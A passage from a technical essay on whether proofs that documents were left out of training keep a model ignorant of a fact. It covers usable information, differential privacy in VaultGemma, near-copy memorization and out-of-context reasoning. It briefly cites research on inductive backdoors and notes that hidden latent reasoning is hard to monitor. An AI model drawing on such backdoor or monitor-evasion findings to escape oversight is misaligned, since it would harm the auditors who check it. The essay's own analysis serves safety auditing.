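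An exclusion claim can fail in two ways. In the harbour example, the retained documents imply the contents of the excluded one. The mutual information is still the full 3 bits, and the developer could in principle lower it by deleting more documents. In the addition example, the model's ability never depended on the excluded sample. The mutual information is already zero, and deleting more samples of the same kind would change nothing. A developer who reported only the mutual information would miss this second failure.

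A real corpus is unlikely to satisfy the independence assumption. Filters select from documents on a single web, where people quote, summarize and answer one another, so the documents a filter keeps depend partly on the ones it removes. To cite the zero, a developer would first have to argue that this dependence doesn't exist, which is most of what premise 3 requires.

Rosati and colleagues also construct a model that has no information about a harmful task but learns it in one training step. The model has a single weight *a*, which it multiplies by an input of +1 or −1. The harmful task is to output the input unchanged. The model is released with *a* = 0, so it always outputs 0, which carries no information about the input. One training step sets *a* to 1, and the model then performs the task perfectly. The example is artificial, but it refutes the general claim that a model with no information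 about a task must be slow to learn it.

Conversely, the weights can keep information that the model's behaviour barely shows. In another of their constructions, a one-weight model starts at zero, trains on one harmful example whose label is +1 or −1, and then trains on safe examples whose labels are all 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the harmful example moves the weight to +0.1 or −0.1, and each safe example shrinks it by a tenth. After sixty safe examples, the weight is about +0.00018 or −0.00018. Anyone testing the model's outputs would see values very close to zero, but the weight still retains the full bit because its sign reveals the label.

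### What a given learner can extract

Shannon's measure counts that bit whether or not anyone can read it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that counts only what a limited observer can use. Let 𝒱 be the set of predictors available to the observer. For a predictor *f*, *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that it gives to the answer *y* after seeing *x*, and −log₂ of that probability is its surprise at the answer. Then

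H_𝒱(*Y* | *X*) = the smallest average surprise that any predictor in 𝒱 achieves after seeing *X*,

I_𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = H_𝒱(*Y* | ∅) − H_𝒱(*Y* | *X*),

where ∅ means that the predictor sees nothing. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, the second quantity equals Shannon's mutual information.

Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a common cipher, under a known public key. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted message has the same Shannon information about any question as the plain one. But a program that can only read English gets almost no usable information from it. Decrypting the message raises the usable information, whereas no processing can raise Shannon information. Xu and colleagues also prove that the usable information is zero whenever *X* and *Y* are independent, but zero usable information doesn't imply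 independence, as the RSA example shows.

For exclusion, let *X* be the retained corpus, *Y* the fact, and 𝒱 everything that a given kind of model could predict after training on that corpus. In the harbour example, suppose the timetable is gone and the remaining documents are less direct. The photograph's caption still mentions the roof over the ferry, but finding the quay requires combining the two notices about the mail boat, and finding the depth requires comparing a table of ships' draughts with a separate chart of the harbour floor. A learner that can only repeat what it has read learns about the roof, which gives it 1 bit and leaves four possible berths. One that can also combine the notices gets 2 bits, and one that can also compare the draughts with the chart gets all 3. Their chances of naming the right berth are 25, 50 and 100 percent.

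The corpus is the same in all three cases. An auditor could train a small model on a committed dataset, find that it does no better than the first of these learners, and approve the exclusion. If the developer then trained a larger model on the same dataset, every Merkle path would still be valid, but the approval would be wrong. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports a similar difference between fine-tuned models, with GPT-4 inferring more than the older GPT-3.5 on every task given to both.

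A more powerful learner doesn't always get more usable information from a corpus. Xu and colleagues prove that a larger 𝒱 never has a higher H_𝒱, but this applies to both terms of the difference. A stronger learner may also guess better without the corpus, so the corpus can help it less. This doesn't happen in the harbour example, because the berths are equally likely and no learner can do better than 3 bits of surprise before reading anything. Size isn't the only factor. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) attributes part of the difference between learners to their inductive biases, the kinds of pattern they pick up most readily.

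If 𝒱 is simple enough, an auditor can estimate the measure from samples with a known margin of error. But the estimate applies only to that 𝒱, and it requires many examples of *Y*, while the ferry's single berth provides only one. Scoring documents one at a time wouldn't solve this. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single inputs, which can be negative if the predictor would do better to ignore the input. Each notice about the mail boat would look harmless on such a score.

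### The price of strict exclusion

A developer can always make the claim safer by deleting more. To restore the full 3 bits of uncertainty about the ferry in the original example, it would have to remove the letter, the photograph and the dredging notice as well as the timetable, even though the dredging notice is useful to every other ship in the harbour. The loss would be worse for hazardous biology. *Connecting the Dots* gives descriptions of standard laboratory protocols as an example of text that could leave implicit evidence of a dangerous fact, and a model would need those same protocols to help with vaccines.

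To exclude the answers to the addition problems, the developer would have to delete everything that teaches arithmetic and accept a model that can't add.

Denning and Schlorer evaluate any protection partly by its information loss, which is the number of harmless statistics the owner withholds plus the noise in those it publishes. At the extreme, the database is perfectly protected but useless. Dwork notes that a system that always returns an empty answer, or pure random noise, clearly preserves privacy.

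Statistical agencies faced the same choice in the 1970s. US law forbade disclosure absolutely, and a subcommittee of the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology observed in its report that a literal reading would stop or drastically reduce the flow of federal statistics. The subcommittee judged that requiring zero risk under Dalenius's definition would end a large proportion of all releases, and it considered that loss too great. It still adopted the definition as a description of what could go wrong, and advised agencies to decide for each release whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

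## Privacy guarantees for single records and facts that many records repeat

Differential privacy, Dwork's replacement for Dalenius's aim, requires a computation to give almost indistinguishable results whether or not the dataset contains any one record. For a language model, the computation is training and the result is the weights, so a model trained under this rule behaves nearly as it would have if the developer had left out any one record. Differential privacy looks like the strongest exclusion proof available because it applies to every record in the corpus without anyone having to list them.

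Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives the usual definition. Let *A* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, *D* and *D′* any two datasets that differ in one record, and *T* any set of possible results. Then *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *T*] + δ.

The number ε limits how much more likely one record can make any result, and δ is a small extra allowance. Since *D* and *D′* can be swapped, the record can't make a result much less likely either. The limit also holds for anything people later do with the weights, such as prompting the model, because those later steps don't use the data again.

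Suppose one training record contains a door's six-digit code, and nothing else in the corpus gives any information about it. A model that never trained on the record would guess the code about once in a million attempts. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training on the record can raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. Vadhan has smaller values in mind, such as 0.1, which would allow a rise of only about 11 percent.

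### Sequences, documents and users

The definition doesn't specify what a record is, so the developer has to choose. For text, a record could be a sequence (a fixed-length run of tokens that the model processes at once), a document, or everything one user wrote. Protecting a larger unit gives a stronger guarantee but is harder to achieve.

Google chose the sequence as the unit of privacy for VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights that it released in September 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) call the sequence a natural unit for this mix of documents, but they would prefer to protect whole users wherever the data map clearly onto users.

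Vadhan insists that δ be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. He imagines a procedure that, half the time, publishes one random record in full. With *n* records, any given record has only a 1 in 2*n* chance of being exposed, so a δ of that size would permit the procedure. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make roughly 13 billion sequences, so its δ of about one in nine billion is large enough to permit such a procedure. Google's training method doesn't expose records this way, but the published ε and δ alone don't rule it out.

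### Clipping and noise

The training method is a modified version of the ordinary one:

1. The developer draws a random batch of sequences for each update of the weights. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000.
2. For each sequence separately, the software computes the change to the weights that this sequence alone would call for. If the change is larger than a fixed limit, the software shrinks it to the limit. This step is called clipping.
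3. The software adds up the clipped changes, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and applies the result to the weights.
4. A separate calculation, called accounting, works out what ε and δ the whole run achieves. VaultGemma's run had 100,000 updates.

Clipping limits how far one sequence can push the weights, and the noise hides a push of that size. But if a thousand sequences in a batch push in the same direction, their combined push can be up to a thousand times the limit while the noise stays the same, so the noise no longer hides it. This is how a privately trained model can learn both English and a widely repeated fact.

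### Why shared facts survive

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) explains the aim of differential privacy with a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a certain man smokes may raise his premiums after reading it. The study may also help him by persuading him to quit. Either way, people know more about him than before. Dwork and Roth nevertheless hold that the study leaked nothing about him, because it would have reached the same conclusion without his record. They want analysts to learn about a population while learning nothing about any individual, so a private study is supposed to find that smoking causes cancer.

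Differential privacy therefore lets a model learn shared facts by design. That suits a hospital with patient records, but it is little help to a regulator worried about a laboratory technique that two hundred papers describe. Differential privacy guarantees only that the model will behave much as it would if any one paper were missing, and leaving out one paper would hardly change what the model learns about the technique.

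### How the guarantee weakens with each copy

The definition still limits the combined effect of several records. We can remove a subject's *k* records one at a time. Each removal introduces another factor of e^ε and another δ, which is multiplied by the factors from earlier removals. After *k* removals, ε has become *k*ε, and δ has become δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((*k*−1)ε)), which is at most *k* · e^((*k*−1)ε) · δ. This result is called group privacy.

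The table applies it to VaultGemma's figures, supposing that *k* sequences contain the door code.

| Sequences with the code | Largest ratio, e^(*k*ε) | Largest added δ | Highest chance of producing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4 in a million |
| 3 | 403 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.04% |
| 6 | 163,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 16% |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 0.07 | almost 100% |
| 12 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.7 | 100% |

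With ten copies the ratio is about 500 million, far more than enough to allow a one-in-a-million guess to become a near certainty. The bound holds for slightly more copies when the text is a long passage that no model could guess, because the chance of producing it stays tiny even after multiplication by 500 million. For such a passage, δ sets the limit on that chance, which is 7 percent for ten copies and 59 percent for eleven. At twelve copies the added δ exceeds 1, so the bound permits any result.

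These figures depend on the method of calculation. Using the exact sum instead of the simpler expression lowers the limit for a long passage to under 1 percent at ten copies and about 46 percent at twelve, but at thirteen the bound no longer rules anything out. Calculating directly from the noise would change the figures again.

An empty bound no longer rules out a leak, but the model may still not leak anything. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, note that provable guarantees are often rather loose, with less real leakage than the calculation allows.

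Developers can also create copies. Google sampled documents from its better sources more than once, up to seven times, and its guarantee counts each repeat as a separate record. A door code that appears on a single web page could therefore end up in seven sequences, and the ratio for seven is about 1.2 million. For most sources, Google sampled a document fewer than three times, which leaves a meaningful limit, though a much weaker one than a reader would expect from the headline ε.

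### What VaultGemma knows

Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", since its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on the sequence. They add that if many sequences contain information relevant to the fact, VaultGemma will in general be able to provide it.

That first statement is fair for the door code but less fair for something a model could partly infer from the rest of its training data, because a factor of 7.4 can raise a 10 percent chance to 74 percent.

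Google's results are consistent with this account but do not test it directly. Its researchers prompted each model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether the continuation matched the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches, in which up to a tenth of the text differed. They detected no memorization in the private model, VaultGemma, but found some in every earlier Gemma model. VaultGemma still had some general knowledge, correctly answering 11.2 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, compared with 6.0 percent for the largest GPT-2.

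VaultGemma knows less than an ordinary model of its size. Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, answered 39.8 percent of the same trivia questions. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap in factual accuracy when the models write longer texts. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 percent, Gemma 3 1B 50.4 percent and GPT-2 39.1 percent. Privacy probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because Google trained VaultGemma with Gemma 2's data mixture and older recipe. Google also didn't sort the trivia questions by how many sequences stated the answer, so its claim about facts found once and facts found many times rests on the mathematics.

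### Copies and near-copies in real corpora

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, none of them trained privately, and searched it for passages from the training data. A passage that occurred ten times in the data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, and passages that occurred once hardly ever appeared. In each of the two web datasets they examined, millions of 400-character passages occurred ten times or more.

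Kandpal and colleagues also compared a model trained on one of these corpora with a model trained on the same corpus after removing repeated passages. In a million text samples from each, the first model reproduced 1,427,212 distinct passages from its training data and the second reproduced 68,090. They advised developers to remove duplicates even when training with differential privacy, because copies and near-copies can still have a large combined effect.

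Near-copies are harder to remove. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, hid made-up 100-token passages in public-domain books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. They tested for the passages with membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A passage inserted once scored 0.59, and one inserted ten times scored 0.90. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens replaced, the score was still 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced it was 0.68, still above the score for a single copy.

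The group's later paper, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, came out in January 2026 and extends the finding to major models. Shilov and de Montjoye report that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Ntumba (2026), in an Imperial College London article about the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, mentions that passages with 1,000 exact copies in real training data also had more than 20,000 near-copies, which standard methods of removing duplicates missed. VaultGemma's guarantee for a single record would give no meaningful bound at far fewer copies than that. A developer who removed every exact copy of such a passage would still leave more than 20,000 near-copies in the data.

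Shilov and de Montjoye found that this kind of memorization depends mostly on shared wording and much less on shared meaning. Twenty unrelated sentences that state the same fact would therefore do little to help a model recite any one of them. But the results of Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that twenty wordings of a fact, each a separate record, may prepare a model to answer questions about it better than twenty copies of one wording.

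### Secrets without borders

A developer could try to fix this by choosing a larger record, so that everything about a secret falls inside one. Brown and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for ordinary language. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Deleting all of Alice's messages leaves Bob's reply, which asks about custody of the children, and his message to Charlie, which says that she is getting divorced. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves the message to Charlie. They found a real case in published emails from the energy company Enron, where an employee had sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. A guarantee for everything she wrote would not have covered it.

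Large groups can also keep secrets. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for about a year before publishing. The subject was as sensitive with 300 people writing about it as it would have been with three, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as the group grows. Even if a developer protected each journalist's entire output with ε = 0.1, the group's ε would be 30, which would allow a ratio of about ten trillion.

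Brown and colleagues conclude that a guarantee for each secret would be ideal. The developer would then have to know where each secret begins and ends, and differential privacy is attractive because it doesn't require that knowledge. A guarantee for each hazardous subject would likewise require the developer to know where each subject begins and ends.

### Every record weakly, or named records completely

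An exclusion proof and a differential privacy guarantee both compare a model with one trained without certain text, but they cover different text. With an exclusion proof, the listed documents have exactly zero influence, however many there are, as long as the weights came from the committed dataset. Differential privacy covers every record, including those nobody thought to list, but each record may still have some influence, and the allowance grows quickly when several records agree. (Near access-freeness, a related guarantee for copyright, makes the comparison with a model that had no access to a particular work.)

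A developer can exclude the documents it knows to be dangerous and train privately on the rest, so that a few dangerous documents missed by the filter have only a limited effect. This would help somewhat where the dangerous material is rare. The model would be less capable, though. By Google's own comparison, VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. An outsider would also have to check that the developer clipped gradients and added noise throughout the run, which a path through a Merkle tree cannot show.

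In the Port Ellery example, a proof that the almanac is absent does not limit what the model learns from the two tables. Training privately on all three sources, with VaultGemma's ε and each source in one sequence, would limit their combined effect to a factor of about 400, so a model that would otherwise produce the right figure one time in ten thousand could produce it at most about one time in 25. If a dozen directories had reprinted the tables, there would be no useful limit. To know which case applies, someone has to find every record that bears on the figure, and neither guarantee helps find them.

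## Rebuilding excluded facts from indirect evidence

Even if a developer deletes the almanac from the Port Ellery corpus, a model that combines the two remaining tables will know the city's population. Premise 3, that everything the weights could hold about the target subject comes from the excluded set, therefore depends partly on how well models reason. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model draws a conclusion from facts in separate training documents without any of those facts in the prompt.

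### Naming Paris from a list of distances

The standard experiment is still the one in *Connecting the Dots*, although its models are now old. The researchers invented labels such as "City 50337" for five real cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 short examples. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and a city the model already knew, such as 16,900 kilometres from City 50337 to Sydney. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized.

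The distance between Sydney and City 50337 puts the hidden city on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from another city narrows the options to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually decides between them. No single example identifies the city as Paris, so a developer who searched this data for documents stating that City 50337 is Paris would have found nothing to remove.

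When asked which city the label stood for, the fine-tuned model answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for random guessing among the five cities. The prompt contained no distances, and the model had no room to write out its reasoning. When asked about typical food in the hidden city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong answers, it assigned the right dish a probability of 57 percent. The training data contained no questions of either kind.

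The researchers ran four more tasks on the same plan:

| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of named coins | How often each coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but a clear lean towards the right answer |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with random names | The formula for each | Right for most simple formulas, weak on more complex ones |
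| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two functions, with no names | Which two of five functions produced them | Poor, but better than chance |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80 percent probability on the right value |

The coin task shows how little each document can contribute. A statistician needs at least 122 flips to tell with 90 percent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. No reviewer would flag a single flip as revealing. Yet the models trained on the 80 percent coin gave the 80 percent answer a higher probability than the other models did, and this difference alone was enough to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

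On the coin, mixture and parity tasks, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at stating the fact behind the training examples, but no better at predicting new examples of the same kind. An auditor who checked how thoroughly each model had learned the retained data would have seen no difference between them.

The researchers were cautious about what this meant for dangerous subjects. They had built each dataset around one hidden structure, with thousands of relevant examples, whereas in a web corpus the hints are scattered among unrelated documents. The results also varied a lot between runs and between wordings of the question. The researchers judged that the models of 2024 were unlikely to reason this way where it mattered for safety, though they thought the variety of ordinary pretraining data might help a model as well as hinder it.

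### Which facts a model manages to combine

Hu and colleagues investigated why their models could not work out one invented person's birth year from another's. Putting the two facts side by side in the same training text raised the score only from 5 percent, which is chance, to 6 percent. Adding thousands of solved examples raised it to 7.5 percent.

Teaching the model to write down the relevant facts before it answered raised its accuracy to 93.5 percent on whether two people had the same birth year, where guessing would score 50 percent. Accuracy on the original question stayed at 7.5 percent. The training text had said that X was born in the same year as Y, but the question started from Y, and the model never retrieved X. Other researchers call this failure the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" often cannot answer when the question starts from B.

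The models could reason but often failed to recall the facts they needed. A model asked for Port Ellery's population can easily multiply 21,000 households by an average size of four, but it first has to recall, unprompted, that it read those two numbers in separate tables.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) helps explain why the two experiments came out so differently. In that study, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o were fine-tuned on invented facts and then asked questions that needed two facts in sequence. They failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when they already knew one of them before fine-tuning. In the city task, GPT-3.5 had to combine new distances with a map of the world it already knew, while Hu and colleagues asked models to join two new facts. The city task also supplied about 5,000 examples for each place, which must have helped.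 If the pattern holds for pretraining, a stray hint is most dangerous when the other fact needed is common textbook knowledge, which a developer cannot remove.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested reasoning from evidence to its best explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, with no samples of their answers. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in one chatbot's style, presented as its own, and asked for its name. It reliably recognized only Pangolin, and it was less likely to give the name Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's answers than after seeing none. It described the behaviour correctly more often than it named the chatbot. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned Axolotl's habit more readily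 if it had first been trained on the description, so the facts affected its later learning even where it could not state them.

Newer models do better, but unevenly. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on facts they already know, with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (radon, since he died at 86). The models had to answer without writing out any steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step questions right. Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested whether models could infer simple relations, such as *a* < *c* after training on *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, and found that they mostly did better than chance but were inconsistent.

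Fine-tuned models also draw conclusions without being asked to. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a model trained only on examples of insecure code later described its own code as insecure. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, researchers trained a model on 90 harmless details from the life of a notorious historical figure, none of which identified him, and the model took on his persona. A reviewer reading the entries one by one would have had no reason to delete any of them.

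### Inference during training and reasoning in use

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, notes that the hidden reasoning can happen either during training or in the forward pass, the single computation that produces the next token. In the city task, it probably happened during training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the distance examples into the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning it on them, it essentially failed to identify the cities, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the answer before anyone asked. However, the researchers had chosen tasks that favour fine-tuning and did not try to improve the prompts. For the question about Tesla's age, the model probably never stored the answer and had to chain the facts in the forward pass. Most current models can also write out their reasoning at length before they answer, recalling one fact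 after another from their weights.

It matters to an auditor whether a model draws the conclusion during training or only in use. If it does so during training, the conclusion is in the weights, and a closed-book question has a fair chance of eliciting it. But the model may answer without any visible reasoning, and *Connecting the Dots* warns that knowledge nobody wrote down is hard to monitor. If the model draws the conclusion only in use, a monitor may be able to read the steps as the model writes them. The weights then hold only the evidence for the conclusion, and the result of any test depends on how long the model may think and how the tester asks.

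### Weapon secrets and public sources

Governments faced this problem with human readers decades ago. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to learn whether a country with modest resources could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. The laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and a third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965. They could use only open literature and unclassified computer support. They had to communicate with their oversight committee in writing, because they might have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. After about three person-years of work, they submitted a design that they considered credible without a test (National Security Archive, 2025).

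It is less clear whether the design would have worked. The laboratory's James Frank called the experiment a success in briefings to officials, and Dobson later recalled Frank telling him that the explosion would have been on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is doubtful. The laboratory's own reviewers wrote that confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted, and their calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures. American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because thousands of test explosions had shown where their equations were wrong, and Wellerstein does not think calculating from first principles can replace that record. He also points out that designing a bomb on paper is far from building one. Documents released since then add Frank's verdict, but the calculations behind it are still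 withheld. The experiment therefore shows that capable people can reach a plausible design from public sources, but not whether this one was correct.

Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it and placed these three in the top quarter of American doctorates. They also knew that a bomb was possible, as everyone did by 1964, whereas the scientists of the Second World War had not been sure. A developer who deletes every design document from a corpus can hardly also delete the knowledge that such weapons exist.

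When the US Department of Energy released the reports, its reviewers blacked out the list of public sources that the physicists had used. Anyone could read each source, but a list of the useful ones would save a newcomer much of the work. Exclusion proofs have the same problem. To let the public check that it left out the right documents on a dangerous subject, a developer would have to publish their titles, which would give newcomers a similar list. It would have to show the titles to an auditor in confidence instead.

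In 1979, the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that everything in the article was available to any diligent reader. The government replied that public information can become dangerous once someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction.

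Warren found some of the material in "scattered public sources" but could not find other concepts anywhere in public. He stressed that an author needs skill to recognize which information is relevant, ask the right questions and make good guesses. He cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The ruling illustrates why excluding documents can fail to exclude the information in them, since the court treated the combination as more revealing than its parts. It does not clearly show that Morland rebuilt a secret from public parts, because the two sides disputed how much of the material was public and the judge did not trace where each idea came from.

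Warren didn't think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb, which takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it could save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid blind alleys. He noted that in the late 1930s, French physicists omitted an idea that now looks elementary from their equations for a chain reaction, and nobody noticed for about a year. The injunction did not last. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979.

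### A counterexample that no document contained

Unlike the Livermore physicists, who were reconstructing something that other people already knew, an AI model helped to find something in July 2026 that nobody knew. The finding concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These are rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then near any given point the rule never sends two different inputs to the same output. The conjecture said that such a rule never sends two different inputs to the same output, however far apart they are, and that another polynomial rule can reverse it.

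The Jacobian conjecture is false. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on July 20 and credited the company's model Claude Fable with work leading to it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The counterexample is a rule that takes three numbers and whose determinant is always −2. It sends the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with a computer proof checker the same day.

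Anyone can check the counterexample in minutes, but finding it was much harder. A rule of this degree has 1,329 coefficients in its determinant that must all cancel, according to Tao's formula, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample. Mathematicians have since explained geometrically why the cancellation occurs, although Tao still finds one step something of a miracle.

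No exclusion proof could have been stronger than the one available here. Before July 2026 nobody had written the formula down, so a developer could truthfully have proved its absence from any corpus in the world. A few days after the discovery, the writer of *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) asked Claude whether mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude answered that it was still an open problem and that no counterexample existed. Its training data evidently did not contain the result. A tester who asked a closed-book question would have recorded this as ignorance, and rightly, on the same subject where another session of work with a Claude model had just produced the answer. (The post doesn't identify which Claude model gave the reply.)

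### Derivable facts and observed facts

Mathematics is the easiest kind of knowledge to rebuild, because it requires no measurements and a model can check its own candidate answers. The result followed entirely from textbook definitions. Other facts depend on how the world happened to turn out. For example, a model cannot deduce the six-digit door code from the discussion of differential privacy if the only record containing it has been removed from the training data.

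For facts like the door code, premise 3 can be true in a strong sense. When a fact is statistically independent of everything in the retained corpus, the usable information defined by Xu and colleagues is zero for every learner. Neither a larger model nor longer reasoning helps. This limit doesn't apply to facts that follow from known principles, and each improvement in reasoning can let a model infer more of them.

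Much practical knowledge is closer to the door code. The record of test explosions that Wellerstein describes came from measurement, as did the corrections weapon designers made because of it. Frank, who oversaw the Livermore physicists' final report, told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on understanding was much harder. The National Security Archive connects his remark to tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice and by working beside others who have it. If someone found by accident that a process works only because a vessel was dirty, nobody would infer that from the theory of the process.

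But observed facts leave traces in other data, and a model can use those traces to infer them. The position of Paris doesn't follow from any principle, but GPT-3.5 recovered it from thousands of retained distances that depended on it. Taylor worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion, which also couldn't be derived from principles alone, using a photograph and some physics. Port Ellery's population is arbitrary too, and it can be calculated from two tables. A developer therefore has to show both that a fact is arbitrary and that all the data reflecting it has been removed, and nobody has a reliable way to find all of that data in a web corpus.

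One objection to filtering is that it can't keep a capable model ignorant. A model that knows chemistry and biology well and reasons well should be able to rebuild any branch of them that the developer cut out, so the developer would have to give up reasoning ability to keep the model ignorant. The objection is right about subjects that consist mostly of principles, and the Jacobian result makes it harder to dismiss. It may also be right about software, since a model can read the program it is attacking and test whether an attack works.

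A model can't deduce facts that nothing in its corpus determines, however well it reasons. A model whose corpus ended in 1930 could be excellent at logic and still be unable to work out who won the 1948 Olympic marathon. A strong reasoner that knows none of a subject's measured values can propose many procedures that might work, but it can't tell which ones do without trying them. Hazardous subjects usually contain both facts that can be deduced from other material and facts that can't. The proportions vary by subject, and specialists in each subject are best placed to estimate them.

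Even when excluded material can be derived, leaving it out can still delay someone who wants to use it. Warren thought that delay could matter a great deal with weapons of mass destruction. The length of the delay depends on who is doing the reasoning. It took about a year for anyone to notice the French physicists' oversight. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge thanked Fable for working on the conjecture during the World Cup final.

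## Paraphrases, synthetic text and distillation

A model has to reason to get Port Ellery's population from two tables, but not if another document repeats the almanac's figure in different words. The developer can still prove that the almanac itself is absent from the training data. Both people and models trained on the excluded documents write such texts. In distillation, where a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), the student can even learn some of the excluded content from text that never mentions it.

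### Quotation, summary and translation

Suppose a newspaper quotes the almanac's sentence about Port Ellery, a local historian summarizes the whole entry, and a Finnish yearbook translates it. A developer can truthfully prove that the almanac is missing from a corpus that contains all three.

Liu and Sharma's finer search hashes every stretch of *L* consecutive tokens, so it would find the quotation if the quotation has at least *L* tokens. With *L* set to 50, the search would miss a quoted sentence of twenty tokens. A smaller *L* would catch that sentence, but also every stock phrase that the almanac shares with other books. The summary shares few long stretches with the almanac, and the translation shares almost none.

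A model can learn to recite the sentence from the newspaper. It can't learn to recite the almanac from the summary, but it can learn every fact that the historian kept. The translation can carry all the facts, and whether the model can then state them in English depends on how well it handles Finnish. (Whether a translation counts as a copy in law is a separate matter.)

Filtering by subject works better on summaries. O'Brien and colleagues' word list would probably catch a summary of a virology paper, because the summary would use many of the paper's technical terms, but an English list would miss most translations. Their classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, so such a check adds little to the computation a developer needs.

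### Text written by a model

Developers also add synthetic text, written by a model, to their corpora. If that model trained on the almanac and the developer asks it for a thousand quiz questions about coastal cities, the figure of 84,000 may enter the corpus in a new sentence. The proof that the almanac is absent remains valid, but the new model can still learn whatever the first model wrote, including its mistakes.

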